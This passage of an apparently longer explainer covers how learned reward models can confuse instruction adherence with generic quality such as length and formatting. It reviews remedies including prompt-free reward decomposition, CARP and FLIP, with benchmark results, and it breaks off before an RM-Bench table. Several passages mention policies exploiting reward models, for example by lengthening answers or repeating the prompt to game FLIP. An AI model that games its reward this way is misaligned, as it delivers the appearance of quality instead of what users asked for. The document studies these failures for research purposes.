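# Separating instruction adherence from general quality in learned reward models

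## What a reward model learns, and the two things its score can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers use it in place of human judgment because people cannot read every response a language model writes during training. The best-known method that uses a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

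The prompt given to a language model contains a request, which sets the task, and sometimes constraints such as a word limit or a required format. A response can score highly because it does what the prompt asks, or because it is long, fluent, well formatted and confident, regardless of the prompt. The score alone does not show which, and training on it strengthens whichever the language model learns more easily.

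### From comparisons to a number

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the method that much later work follows. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each pair of responses in a ranking is one comparison, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

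The Bradley–Terry model turns noisy choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a person picking one response over another equals its share of their combined strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$, which may take any value. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the share becomes

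$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The difference inside the last brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people choose the first response, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison they score the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, then adjust the network to lower the loss

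$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and rises to 3.05 when it trails by 3, so the pairs that the network orders wrongly have the largest effect on its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences". The procedure does not use the person's reason for choosing $y_c$.

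Developers then use the finished model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model (the policy, in this setting) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Unchecked, this would carry the policy into odd text that happens to score well, so the InstructGPT recipe subtracts a penalty for drift. The policy $\pi$ trains to maximize the average of

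$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $d$ measures the drift, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it.

### Adherence and generic quality

Instruction adherence is how fully a response does what its prompt asks, including any constraints. Generic quality covers the features that make a response look good under almost any prompt, such as fluency, detail, formatting and a confident tone.

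A model could give two very different responses to the prompt "In two sentences, explain why the sky is blue." One is plain and follows the instruction: "Air scatters short wavelengths of sunlight far more than long ones. Blue light therefore reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." The other runs to five paragraphs, with headings and bold terms, and also explains red sunsets. Its claims are all true and it is better written, but it breaks the two-sentence limit, which is the prompt's only constraint.

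In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a test set called LLMBar around this opposition. They define instruction following as the ability to parse open-ended instructions and "adhere to the specified requirements", and contrast it with superficial qualities such as an engaging tone. They report that expert annotators agreed 94% of the time on their pairs, against 66% and 63% in two earlier datasets of general preferences. Part of that difference comes from selection, because they discarded or rewrote pairs with no objectively better response. Still, people can evidently judge adherence with some consistency when asked to.

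Ordinary comparison data does not separate instruction adherence from general quality. The InstructGPT contractors rated overall quality on a seven-point scale and separately noted whether a response failed the task and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, but the reward model's loss used only their rankings.

Adherence and generic quality also sometimes overlap. Extra detail is padding when the prompt asks for two sentences, but it is part of adherence when the prompt asks for a thorough explanation. Truth counts toward both. Someone who asks why the sky is blue wants the real reason, so a false answer fails the request, and a false statement would also make a response to nearly any other prompt worse. Unstated wishes blur the line too. A person who asks for a letter to a landlord probably wants a civil one, and the InstructGPT contractors were told to infer such intentions.

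Even a written constraint may lack a clear standard. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "write with a funny tone". A two-sentence limit is much easier to check, and much of the evidence on adherence comes from constraints of that kind. A reward model that scores sentence counts accurately may still be wrong about whether a response answers the question.

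### What the loss leaves free, and what it does not

Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to every score for that prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. The new reward gap is

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Every predicted probability and the loss stay the same. No number of comparisons can determine $c(x)$, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT developers used a simple case of this freedom when they shifted all rewards by one constant so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

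The freedom is harmless in both of the main uses. Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, so the offset cannot alter the winner. For reinforcement learning, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that maximizes the penalized objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response to $x$, and normalizing the probabilities cancels that factor. The offset matters only when someone pools responses to different prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examines this use.

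A term that depends only on the response does not cancel when two responses are compared. If the reward is a sum, $r(x,y) = a(x,y) + g(y)$, the gap between the two responses includes $g(y_1) - g(y_2)$. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls $g$ the prompt-free reward and $a$ the prompt-related reward. The two answers about the sky might score as follows, using invented figures.

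| Prompt | Response | Prompt-related | Prompt-free | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In two sentences…" | plain, two sentences | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "In two sentences…" | polished, five paragraphs | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "In detail…" | plain, two sentences | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "In detail…" | polished, five paragraphs | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The polished response gets the higher reward under both prompts, but it should not under the first. Adding 10 to both rewards in the first two rows would not change this error. Best-of-n would return the polished five-paragraph response. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the error. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the policy starts equally likely to write either response, then by the formula above, training makes it about seven times as likely to write the polished one as the other.

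The prompt does affect this imaginary reward model's scores, since the gap in favor of the polished response widens from 1 to 5 when the prompt asks for detail. The model gives the constraint some weight, but too little to reverse the order. A test that only checked whether the score changed would still pass it.

Prompt-free reward is reasonable in itself, since clear prose is valuable in almost any response, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs a broken instruction. It is also different from generic quality. A reward model might give more credit for headings under essay prompts than under coding prompts, even when neither prompt mentions headings. That credit depends on the prompt but has nothing to do with adherence.

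### The benchmarks

Some benchmarks test reward models and others test policies, and it is hard to tell which from their names. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presents a prompt with two responses and counts a win when the reward model scores the better one higher. Some of the rejected responses look polished but answer the wrong prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks for the one right response among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. It also includes a subset on precise constraints.

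The IFEval benchmark (Zhou and colleagues) tests policies on 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that short programs can check, such as word counts and required keywords. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints that programs can also check, because many models had overfitted to the IFEval types.

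Two benchmarks are called IFBench, one for policies and one for reward models. The reward-model benchmark came a few months earlier, in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It has 444 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response satisfies every constraint and the other breaks at least one. An "IFBench score" may therefore measure how well a policy follows constraints or how well a reward model detects violations, and the two scores are not comparable.

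### Six views and three questions

Researchers disagree about why reward models mix up general quality with adherence, so they propose different remedies. Mao and colleagues blame comparison training, in which a model can rank most pairs correctly without using the prompt, and they change the training to correct this. Others blame surface biases, mainly length and style, and try to subtract them from the reward. Another approach scores named attributes separately, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and then combines the scores. Checklist and rubric methods list what each prompt requires and grade the response on each item. A single reward model can also take the criterion as an input, so that it can score adherence or style as needed.

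The remaining view is that adherence should not be rewarded separately from quality. One reason for it is that the policies Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraint checks tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary preference reward to counter this.

Experiments can test three questions on which these views differ. The first is whether reward models change their ranking of responses when the prompt changes. If they mostly do, neglect of the prompt cannot be the whole explanation, though a ranking can stay wrong even when the gap between the scores changes, as in the invented figures above.

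A reward model can be tested on pairs of responses where one follows an instruction and the other breaks it. In some pairs the two are otherwise equally good, and in others the one that breaks the instruction is otherwise better. Scoring the compliant response higher only when quality is equal would suggest that the model gives the violation too little weight, which subtraction might fix. Failing on both kinds of pair would mean that the model doesn't detect the violation, in which case a checklist or an explicit criterion would help more.

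A remedy that separates instruction adherence from general quality on a fixed collection of responses may not hold up when a policy is trained with the reward model, because training changes the responses that the model has to score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, replacing it with another, and overcorrecting it can look identical on a fixed collection.

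## The view that comparison training lets a model neglect the prompt

Mao and colleagues start from the fact that a given pair of responses in ordinary comparison data almost always appears with only one prompt, because the space of possible responses is so much larger than any dataset. The loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and a network can achieve this by learning what good responses look like without using the prompt. The data would expose this shortcut only if the same pair appeared again under a prompt that reversed the preference.

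If the data compares the two answers about the sky only under the prompt that asks for detail, people choose the five-paragraph answer. Two rules explain their choice equally well: give detail when the prompt asks for it, or write long answers with headings. The model may learn either rule.

This shows that neglect is possible, not that it happens. The prompt can matter even if no pair of responses repeats exactly. In a dataset with many requests for brevity and many for detail, people will have chosen the shorter response in many pairs and the longer one in many others. A network that scores responses without the prompt can fit both groups only by memorizing individual responses. Ignoring the prompt works best when the chosen response also looks better on its own. That is probably common, because both responses in a pair usually come from models answering the same prompt. If both follow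 it about equally well, quality decides the comparison and the label holds little information about adherence.

### What a prompt swap can show

Mao and colleagues looked for the effect in QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model that scores well on common benchmarks. They took pairs from two datasets in its training data and computed each pair's reward gap under its own prompt, then under random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centered near their original values. The paper plots means and standard deviations but doesn't give a number for the share of the gap that remains.

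They conclude that the reward gap depends mostly on the responses. But a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, and it is unclear what a sound reward model should do then. If the new prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe, neither answer about the sky is useful, so the prompt-related reward of both is zero. With the invented figures from the earlier table, the polished answer still leads by 3, its prompt-free advantage. That is midway between its lead of 1 under the two-sentence prompt and its lead of 5 under the prompt that asked for detail. A swap test would therefore make this imaginary model look as if it ignored the prompt, even though it responds strongly to relevant prompts.

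A person choosing the better reply to the soup request would have little to judge except the writing, or might prefer the shorter answer because it wastes less time. A sound model could therefore reasonably keep a score gap that came from clarity or truth, though it should lose one that came from adherence. Because the swap pools both kinds of pairs, a surviving gap may mean either that the model neglects the prompt or that the two responses followed the original prompt equally well.

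A sharper test would use a new prompt that suits both responses but reverses which one is better, as "In two sentences" and "In detail" do for the sky answers. The RMGAP benchmark and the prompt substitutions in *Poolwise* provide evidence on whether the ranking changes. The swap on QRM-Llama3-8B shows only that, on its own training pairs, most of the model's preference does not depend on which prompt it is given.

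### Splitting the reward gap

The decomposition of reward gives each pair a number for this. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the reward gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. With $a$ for the prompt-related reward and $g$ for the prompt-free reward, as before, the gap splits into

$$\Delta r(x) = \Delta a(x) + \Delta g,$$

where $\Delta g$ is the same under every prompt. The equation alone settles nothing, since one can add any amount to $\Delta g$ and subtract it from $\Delta a(x)$ at every prompt. Some further rule has to fix the amount.

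Mao and colleagues average preference probabilities over prompts instead of averaging rewards. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, whereas a rare extreme reward can dominate an average. In their example, two responses are paired with the same range of prompts. Under one prompt in a thousand, the first response gets a reward of a million and the second gets 0. Under all the others, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The first response has a far higher average reward, 1,000 against 0.999, although the second wins under 99.9% of the prompts.

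To state what a good split requires, they define four random labels. Each records whether the first response wins in a comparison from the dataset:

- $W$ uses the full reward, so the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta r(x))$.
- $\tilde W$ also uses the full reward, but its probability is the average of $\sigma(\Delta r(x))$ over the prompts that might go with the pair.
- $Z$ uses only the prompt-related part, with probability $\sigma(\Delta a(x))$.
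- $\tilde Z$ uses only the prompt-free part, with probability $\sigma(\Delta g)$.

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The split has to satisfy

$$I(Z;\tilde W) = 0, \qquad I(\tilde Z;\tilde W) = I(\tilde Z;W).$$

The left equation keeps prompt-free preference out of $a$ by requiring that the label from the prompt-related part carry no information about the preference that remains after averaging over prompts. The right equation keeps the prompt out of $g$. If $\tilde Z$ held any information about particular prompts, it would carry more information about $W$, which depends on the prompt, than about $\tilde W$, which does not.

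A useless split also passes both conditions. If $\Delta a$ is $+\infty$ everywhere and $\Delta g$ is $-\infty$, then $Z$ is always a win and $\tilde Z$ is always a loss. Constants carry no information, so every term above is zero. To exclude this case, Mao and colleagues also require the split to maximize the entropy of $Z$. Entropy measures how uncertain a label is, and a two-valued label has the highest entropy when both values are equally likely.

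They prove that the condition on the right holds whenever $g$ depends on the response alone. They also prove that a split reaches the maximum if, for every pair, the prompt-related part favors neither response on average. Substituting $\Delta r(x) - \Delta g$ for $\Delta a(x)$ gives an equation with one unknown:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1,y_2}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta g)\big] = \tfrac12 .$$

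The proof does not show that this split is the only possible one. The information conditions constrain averages over the whole dataset, while the equation fixes the split for each pair of responses, so other splits could also satisfy the conditions. The equation is best read as a sensible definition that the conditions permit. It defines the prompt-free gap as the amount that must be subtracted so that neither response is favored overall across prompts.

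Solving the equation takes no extra model, because the left side falls steadily as $\Delta g$ rises and a binary search will find the answer. Suppose rewards lie between −4 and 4, so the prompt-free gap must lie between −8 and 8, and a pair has gaps of 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts. At the midpoint, 0, the average preference is 0.65, which is above one half, so the answer is higher. At 4 the average is 0.11 and at 2 it is 0.35, so the answer is below 2. At 1 the remaining gaps are 2, 0 and −2, which give preferences of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 and an average of exactly one half. The prompt-free gap is therefore 1, and the remaining gaps are what each prompt contributes.

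In this symmetrical case, the prompt-free gap equals the ordinary mean, but it would not if one gap were extreme. If the gap of 3 were 30 instead, the mean would rise from 1 to 10, while the prompt-free gap would rise only to about 1.35, because a preference probability cannot exceed 1.

### Which prompts count

The hardest choice in computing the average is how to estimate $x \mid y_1,y_2$, the distribution of prompts that might have produced this pair of responses. A dataset with one prompt per pair provides almost no information about this distribution. By Bayes' rule, a prompt's weight is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the probability of the two responses given that prompt. Developers with access to the language model that wrote the responses can compute this probability token by token. For long responses, that would usually put nearly all the weight on the pair's own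 prompt, since a page about blue light is extremely unlikely as an answer to a request for soup.

For other datasets, Mao and colleagues set the weights by hand. The pair's own prompt gets a weight $p$, and $K-1$ other prompts from the dataset share the remaining $1-p$ equally. The result depends heavily on $p$. If the gaps are again 3, 1 and −1, with 3 the gap under the pair's own prompt, equal weights give a prompt-free gap of 1, and the prompt contributes 2. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the prompt-free gap rises to 2.4 and the prompt contributes only 0.6. At $p=1$ the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate, reasoning that no other prompt is available to confirm that the preference depends on this one.

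So the prompt-free gap depends on both the reward model and the assumed prompts, as they acknowledge when they call it a joint product of the reward and the data distribution. It also has the same ambiguity as the swap, because when the other prompts are random, much of the average consists of preferences between two responses that are irrelevant to the prompt.

### Training on pairs that need the prompt

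The training method uses the decomposition only to select training pairs, and keeps the usual loss. At each step it samples pairs, computes the prompt-free gap of each (chosen minus rejected), and updates the network only on pairs whose gap falls below a threshold. The others return to the pool a limited number of times, because their gaps may shrink as the network changes. The threshold is a moving average of the boundary between two clusters, into which the method sorts the gaps in each batch.

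In a pair with a low prompt-free gap, the chosen response does not look better than the rejected one when the prompt is ignored. An update on such a pair must either strengthen the model's prompt-related preference or weaken its bias against the chosen response, and both are desirable. Pairs with a high prompt-free gap are less useful for training. If the prompt-related gap is also high, the model already ranks the pair confidently and the loss is nearly flat. If the prompt-related gap is low, the update may only increase the model's prompt-independent bias.

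The method does not use the prompt-related part as a reward by itself, because a real reward model may not be a sum of two parts. Mao and colleagues tested whether the selection of pairs would still work if the reward were not a sum, by simulating a reward that multiplies a length factor by a factor that depends on the prompt. For most pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, the computed prompt-free gap was still small, so the method would still have trained on them.

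The threshold has a drawback in principle. It holds back pairs whose prompt-free gap is large because the chosen response is clearer and more accurate than its rival, along with pairs whose gap is large only because the chosen response is longer.

Two experiments with artificial data illustrate the rule's effect. Both used SHP, an open preference dataset, and a reward model built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In one, the researchers assembled pairs so that the chosen response was longer in 80% of them and shorter in 20%. Under plain training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the rest, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. Under the new rule, the pairs clustered around a small prompt-free gap and a positive prompt-related gap.

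The other experiment created pairs whose preferred response reverses when the prompt changes, which ordinary data lacks. For half of the SHP pairs, the researchers added a copy with the labels swapped and a sentence appended to the prompt. The sentence asked for a response "as short as possible" if the originally chosen response was the longer one, and "as long as possible" otherwise. A network that used only the responses would receive opposite labels for the same pair and learn nothing from it. Plain training did worse, producing a network that favored the responses people had originally rejected, apparently because the added copies were easier to fit by length.

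A third experiment used 300,000 ordinary comparisons and larger base models, and included a rival method from *RRM* (2024). *RRM* argues that reward training fails to distinguish contextual signals from "context-free artifacts". Its method adds comparisons between a prompt's own responses and random responses to other prompts, and labels some of the added comparisons as ties. A tie is the natural label when both responses belong to other prompts, and training on it would directly remove the gap that remained in the swap test. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a separate work on reward hacking, also reports that this augmentation is effective. Mao and colleagues object that the augmentation updates the network on artificial mismatches, which may disturb the preferences people expressed. Their method scores mismatched prompts but trains only on the original data.

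The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 length bias, 1B model | plain | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| | low-gap pairs first | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Added length requests, 1B model | plain | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
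| | low-gap pairs first | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| 300,000 ordinary pairs, 8B model | plain | 93 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 72 |
| | RRM | 95 | 56 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| | low-gap pairs first | 96 | 59 | 81 | 89 | 82 |

The new rule had the highest average throughout, and the order was the same for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 66% for plain training, 70% for RRM and 75% for the new rule. Chat Hard is the most relevant column for adherence, though, because it includes the polished responses to the wrong prompt. With the length-biased data, the Chat Hard score changed by 1.3 points, which is within two standard deviations, and stayed far below the 50% expected from guessing. The large gains in that experiment were in Chat and Safety. With ordinary data and a bigger model, Chat Hard improved from about 50% to 59%.

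In the experiment with length requests, a model trained on the original pairs alone averaged 52.0%, so the new rule undid nearly all of the damage that the added copies had caused. It did so mainly by giving priority to the original pairs. RewardBench does not show whether the resulting model would prefer the shorter response when a prompt asks for one, which the added copies could have taught it.

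The improvement carried over to choosing responses. The researchers used best-of-n sampling with 32 answers per prompt and had a judge model compare each chosen answer with a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Adjusted for length, the win rate was 35.8% with the plain reward model, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with the new rule. The gain is real but may not come from better use of the prompt, because skipping pairs that a network already ranks confidently can help training by itself. A control that held back pairs with a large total gap would show how much the decomposition adds.

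### Guessing the prompt from the response

Another way to make a reward depend on the prompt is to test whether one can infer the prompt from the response. This should be possible if the response answers the prompt. Padding and flattery don't help identify the prompt because they fit any prompt.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Their method, CARP, first trains a decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different large language models. The decoder predicts the prompt's embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the text, from a sparse representation of a response. Because the four responses to a prompt address the same request in different styles, the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common. The alignment score is the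 squared error of the prediction, so a lower score means a better match.

Two theorems support the claim that the score depends little on style. They assume that a response's representation is the sum of a part due to the prompt's intention and a part due to style, and that style is independent of the prompt. In practice, style often depends on the prompt. Responses to essay prompts tend to have headings and responses to coding prompts tend to have code blocks, so a decoder could use these patterns as clues to the prompt.

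To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues took 300 comparisons on helpfulness, mathematics and safety, and had a language model rewrite each chosen response to be longer or more flattering without changing its content. The decoder, trained on four responses per prompt, gave the original a better score than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. With one response per prompt, accuracy fell to 79.3%, and training on four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%.

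The same decoder then compared the chosen responses with the ones that people had rejected. It favored the chosen response 48.7% of the time, which with 300 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing. Lu and colleagues set 50% as the target because a score that reproduced the human labels would add nothing to them, and they describe their score as complementary to preference. They therefore count the drop from 60.0% with ordinary embeddings to 48.7% with the sparse representation as an improvement.

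If people choose responses partly because they follow the prompt, a measure of adherence should predict their choices somewhat better than chance. The decoder scored 47% on the mathematics pairs, where the two responses are unlikely to have followed the prompt equally well, because a wrong solution fails the request. But a wrong solution still reveals which problem it was meant to solve. This suggests that the score measures whether a response is about the prompt and free of padding, which is only part of doing what the prompt asks. The result is also hard to reconcile with the assumption, in the causal argument for CARP, that chosen responses usually capture the prompt's intention better than rejected ones. Across the 70,000 training pairs, the chosen responses scored only slightly better.

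CARP adds the score to the ordinary loss. With $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the alignment scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

When the chosen response matches the prompt better, the added term is negative, which raises the loss and makes the network learn more from that pair. The network learns less when the rejected response matches better. Because the scores differ by so little, the researchers set $k$ to 64,000 for their larger model. This turns a difference of 0.005 into 320, which is far larger than any normal reward gap, so for some pairs the decoder effectively determines whether the network learns from them at all.

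A good response to a harmful request declines it, so it may match the prompt worse than a response that complies. CARP therefore drops the added term when the chosen response's score is worse than the rejected response's by more than 0.005, which affects about 7% of pairs. For the smaller model, accuracy on RewardBench's safety category was 83% under plain training, 79% with this cutoff, and 66% with a cutoff so high that the term was almost never dropped.

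On RewardBench, CARP raised the overall accuracy of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters to 86.8%, from 83.2% with plain training, while RRM reached 85.9%. For a model with 2 billion parameters, RRM scored highest at 75.5%, against 74.5% for CARP and 72.5% for plain training. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its results on this same benchmark, which slightly favors CARP, and they had to adapt RRM's ties to a loss that doesn't allow them. Neither method is clearly better on these figures.

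Their strongest evidence for the neglect argument comes from an experiment with rewrites of the same answer. One long version stayed on topic and another drifted slightly from the question. The plain 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the plain 2-billion-parameter model preferred it 39.8% of the time. CARP raised these figures to 64.2% and 56.4%. Both versions were fluent, and ordinary comparison training left the models unable to tell which one served the prompt better, at least when the drift was mild.

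### FLIP and the limits of recovery

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without training anything. Its method, FLIP, shows a language model only the response and asks it to infer the single instruction that most plausibly led to that response. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred and original instructions, measured by the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of inferred words that occur in the original instruction and the share of original words that occur in the inferred one.

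For the sky prompt, suppose a model infers "Explain why the sky is blue" from the plain answer. After removing articles, all five of its words occur in the original prompt, which has eight, so the F1 score is 0.77. From the polished answer, the model might infer "Explain why the sky is blue and why sunsets are red." Only five of those ten words match, so the score drops to 0.56. FLIP would pick the right answer, but only because the polished one strayed to sunsets. The two-sentence limit appears in neither inferred prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice.

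The benchmark results follow this pattern closely. Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models, with at most 8 billion parameters each, on four subsets of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. They compared FLIP with prompting the same models to act as judges.

| Subset | FLIP | Best judging method |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on the request) | 59.6 | 27.3 |
| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 |
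| Math | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| Precise constraints | 23.3 | 18.0 |

The abstract reports that FLIP improves on the judges by an average of 79.6%. This figure is relative, and it is partly due to a scoring rule that counts unreadable verdicts as errors. When the researchers kept only valid outputs, FLIP averaged 40.2% and the best judging method averaged 34.3%. FLIP's advantage remained large on Focus but disappeared on precise constraints, where FLIP scored 29.0% and the best judging method scored 29.5%.

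FLIP also worked as a training reward. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on 12,000 real user prompts. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model computed the reward, the policy's IFEval accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.3% under FLIP and to 78.0% under a judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy reached 78.6% under FLIP and 78.2% under a judge. Policies did not exploit FLIP by repeating the prompt inside the response, though in theory they could have. The share of responses that reproduced the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3% during training, and the share that paraphrased it barely changed.

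Against the obvious objection that FLIP measures only instruction following and misses truth and depth, Wang and colleagues argue that other failings also distort the inferred instruction. If someone asks which animal symbolizes the United States and the response says pandas, a model may infer that the question was about China. An incomplete answer may suggest a narrower question. They add that FLIP also beats judges on mathematics and factuality, and they compare it to BLEU, which measures word overlap and is a useful but imperfect proxy for translation quality.

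FLIP catches the error in the panda example because the error points to a different question, but most errors don't. An arithmetic slip in a proof leaves the problem recognizable, and FLIP scores barely above guessing on mathematics (27.2%) and factuality (27.9%). The charge is therefore mostly right about what FLIP misses. But it overstates how well FLIP measures instruction following, since FLIP did no better than chance on precise constraints. FLIP is good at detecting whether a response addresses the request it was given, and the results for CARP's decoder suggest the same.

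Wang and colleagues also report results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of ordinary scalar reward models trained on 26 million carefully curated comparisons. On Focus, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters picked the right response out of four 79.5% of the time, and one with 1.7 billion did so 88.5% of the time. The wrong responses in that subset mainly fail by straying from the request, so a network that scored responses alone could hardly do this well. Enough good comparisons can evidently teach a reward model to use the request. On precise constraints, the same two models ranked the compliant response first 40.0% and 44.4% of the time, which is above chance but less than half.

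## The view that the fault lies in removable biases such as length and style

The Skywork results suggest that a reward model can learn to use the request. If so, its remaining errors might come from a few surface features that raise the score wherever they appear. The features most often suspected are long responses, bold text and bulleted lists. On this view, the rest of the reward is sound, and developers need only identify each feature, measure its contribution to the score and remove that contribution.

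Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write the assumption as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\big(c(y)\big).$$

Here $c(y)$ is a measurable feature of the response, such as its number of characters, $b$ is the bonus that the feature earns, and $r^*$ is the reward without the bonus. The bonus is only part of the prompt-free reward, which can also include credit for clarity and truth. Subtracting the bonus for a known feature is meant to preserve that credit, but it doesn't remove biases that nobody has identified.

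### How length bias came to light

Singhal and colleagues examined how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). As Huang and colleagues recount, a reward based purely on length reproduced most of policies' improvement from existing reward models. Some of that improvement may have been real, since people often want more detail. But a reward model that hardly outperforms a measure of length has learned little about what each prompt requires.

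Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop responses from growing longer, and *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their attempts. Policies still wrote longer responses than before, despite stronger penalties for drift and a cutoff for long outputs. Rebalancing the reward model's training data either lowered the model's accuracy or left much of the correlation with length.

In preference data, the preferred responses tend to be longer and more heavily formatted, so a reward model can learn to favor both traits. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and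 239. Bold text appeared in 43% of the responses GPT-4 preferred and 17% of those it rejected. These figures alone do not establish a bias, because better language models may write longer and more formatted answers.

To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues took responses with a given pattern, removed the pattern, and had preference models compare the two versions. A model unaffected by format would choose each version half the time. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a widely used scalar reward model, chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time and the version with a list 68.5%, but the version with emojis only 15%. A later model, retrained from FsfairX on data meant to remove other biases, chose the version with a list 84% of the time.

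Very little data is enough to create such a preference. The researchers took UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4, deleted every sample with the pattern in question, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% the figure was 77.5%. For bold text, adding pairs at the same 0.7% share raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

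The added pairs are an extreme case because format is the only difference the network can learn from. In ordinary data, a response with a list usually differs from the alternative in other ways too. Still, a developer who hopes to prevent format bias by filtering would have to catch nearly every such pair.

### Crossing correctness with style

A reward model's preference for lists does little harm if it only decides between responses that are otherwise equally good. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style outweighs correctness. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most cases, so a reward model could not identify the correct one by recognizing the stronger writer. In chat, the incorrect response contains factual errors that the researchers induced. In mathematics and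 code, it is a failed attempt at the problem.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the three Normal ones the styles match, and in the three Hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. These are some of the 2024 scores, in percent, where guessing gives 50:

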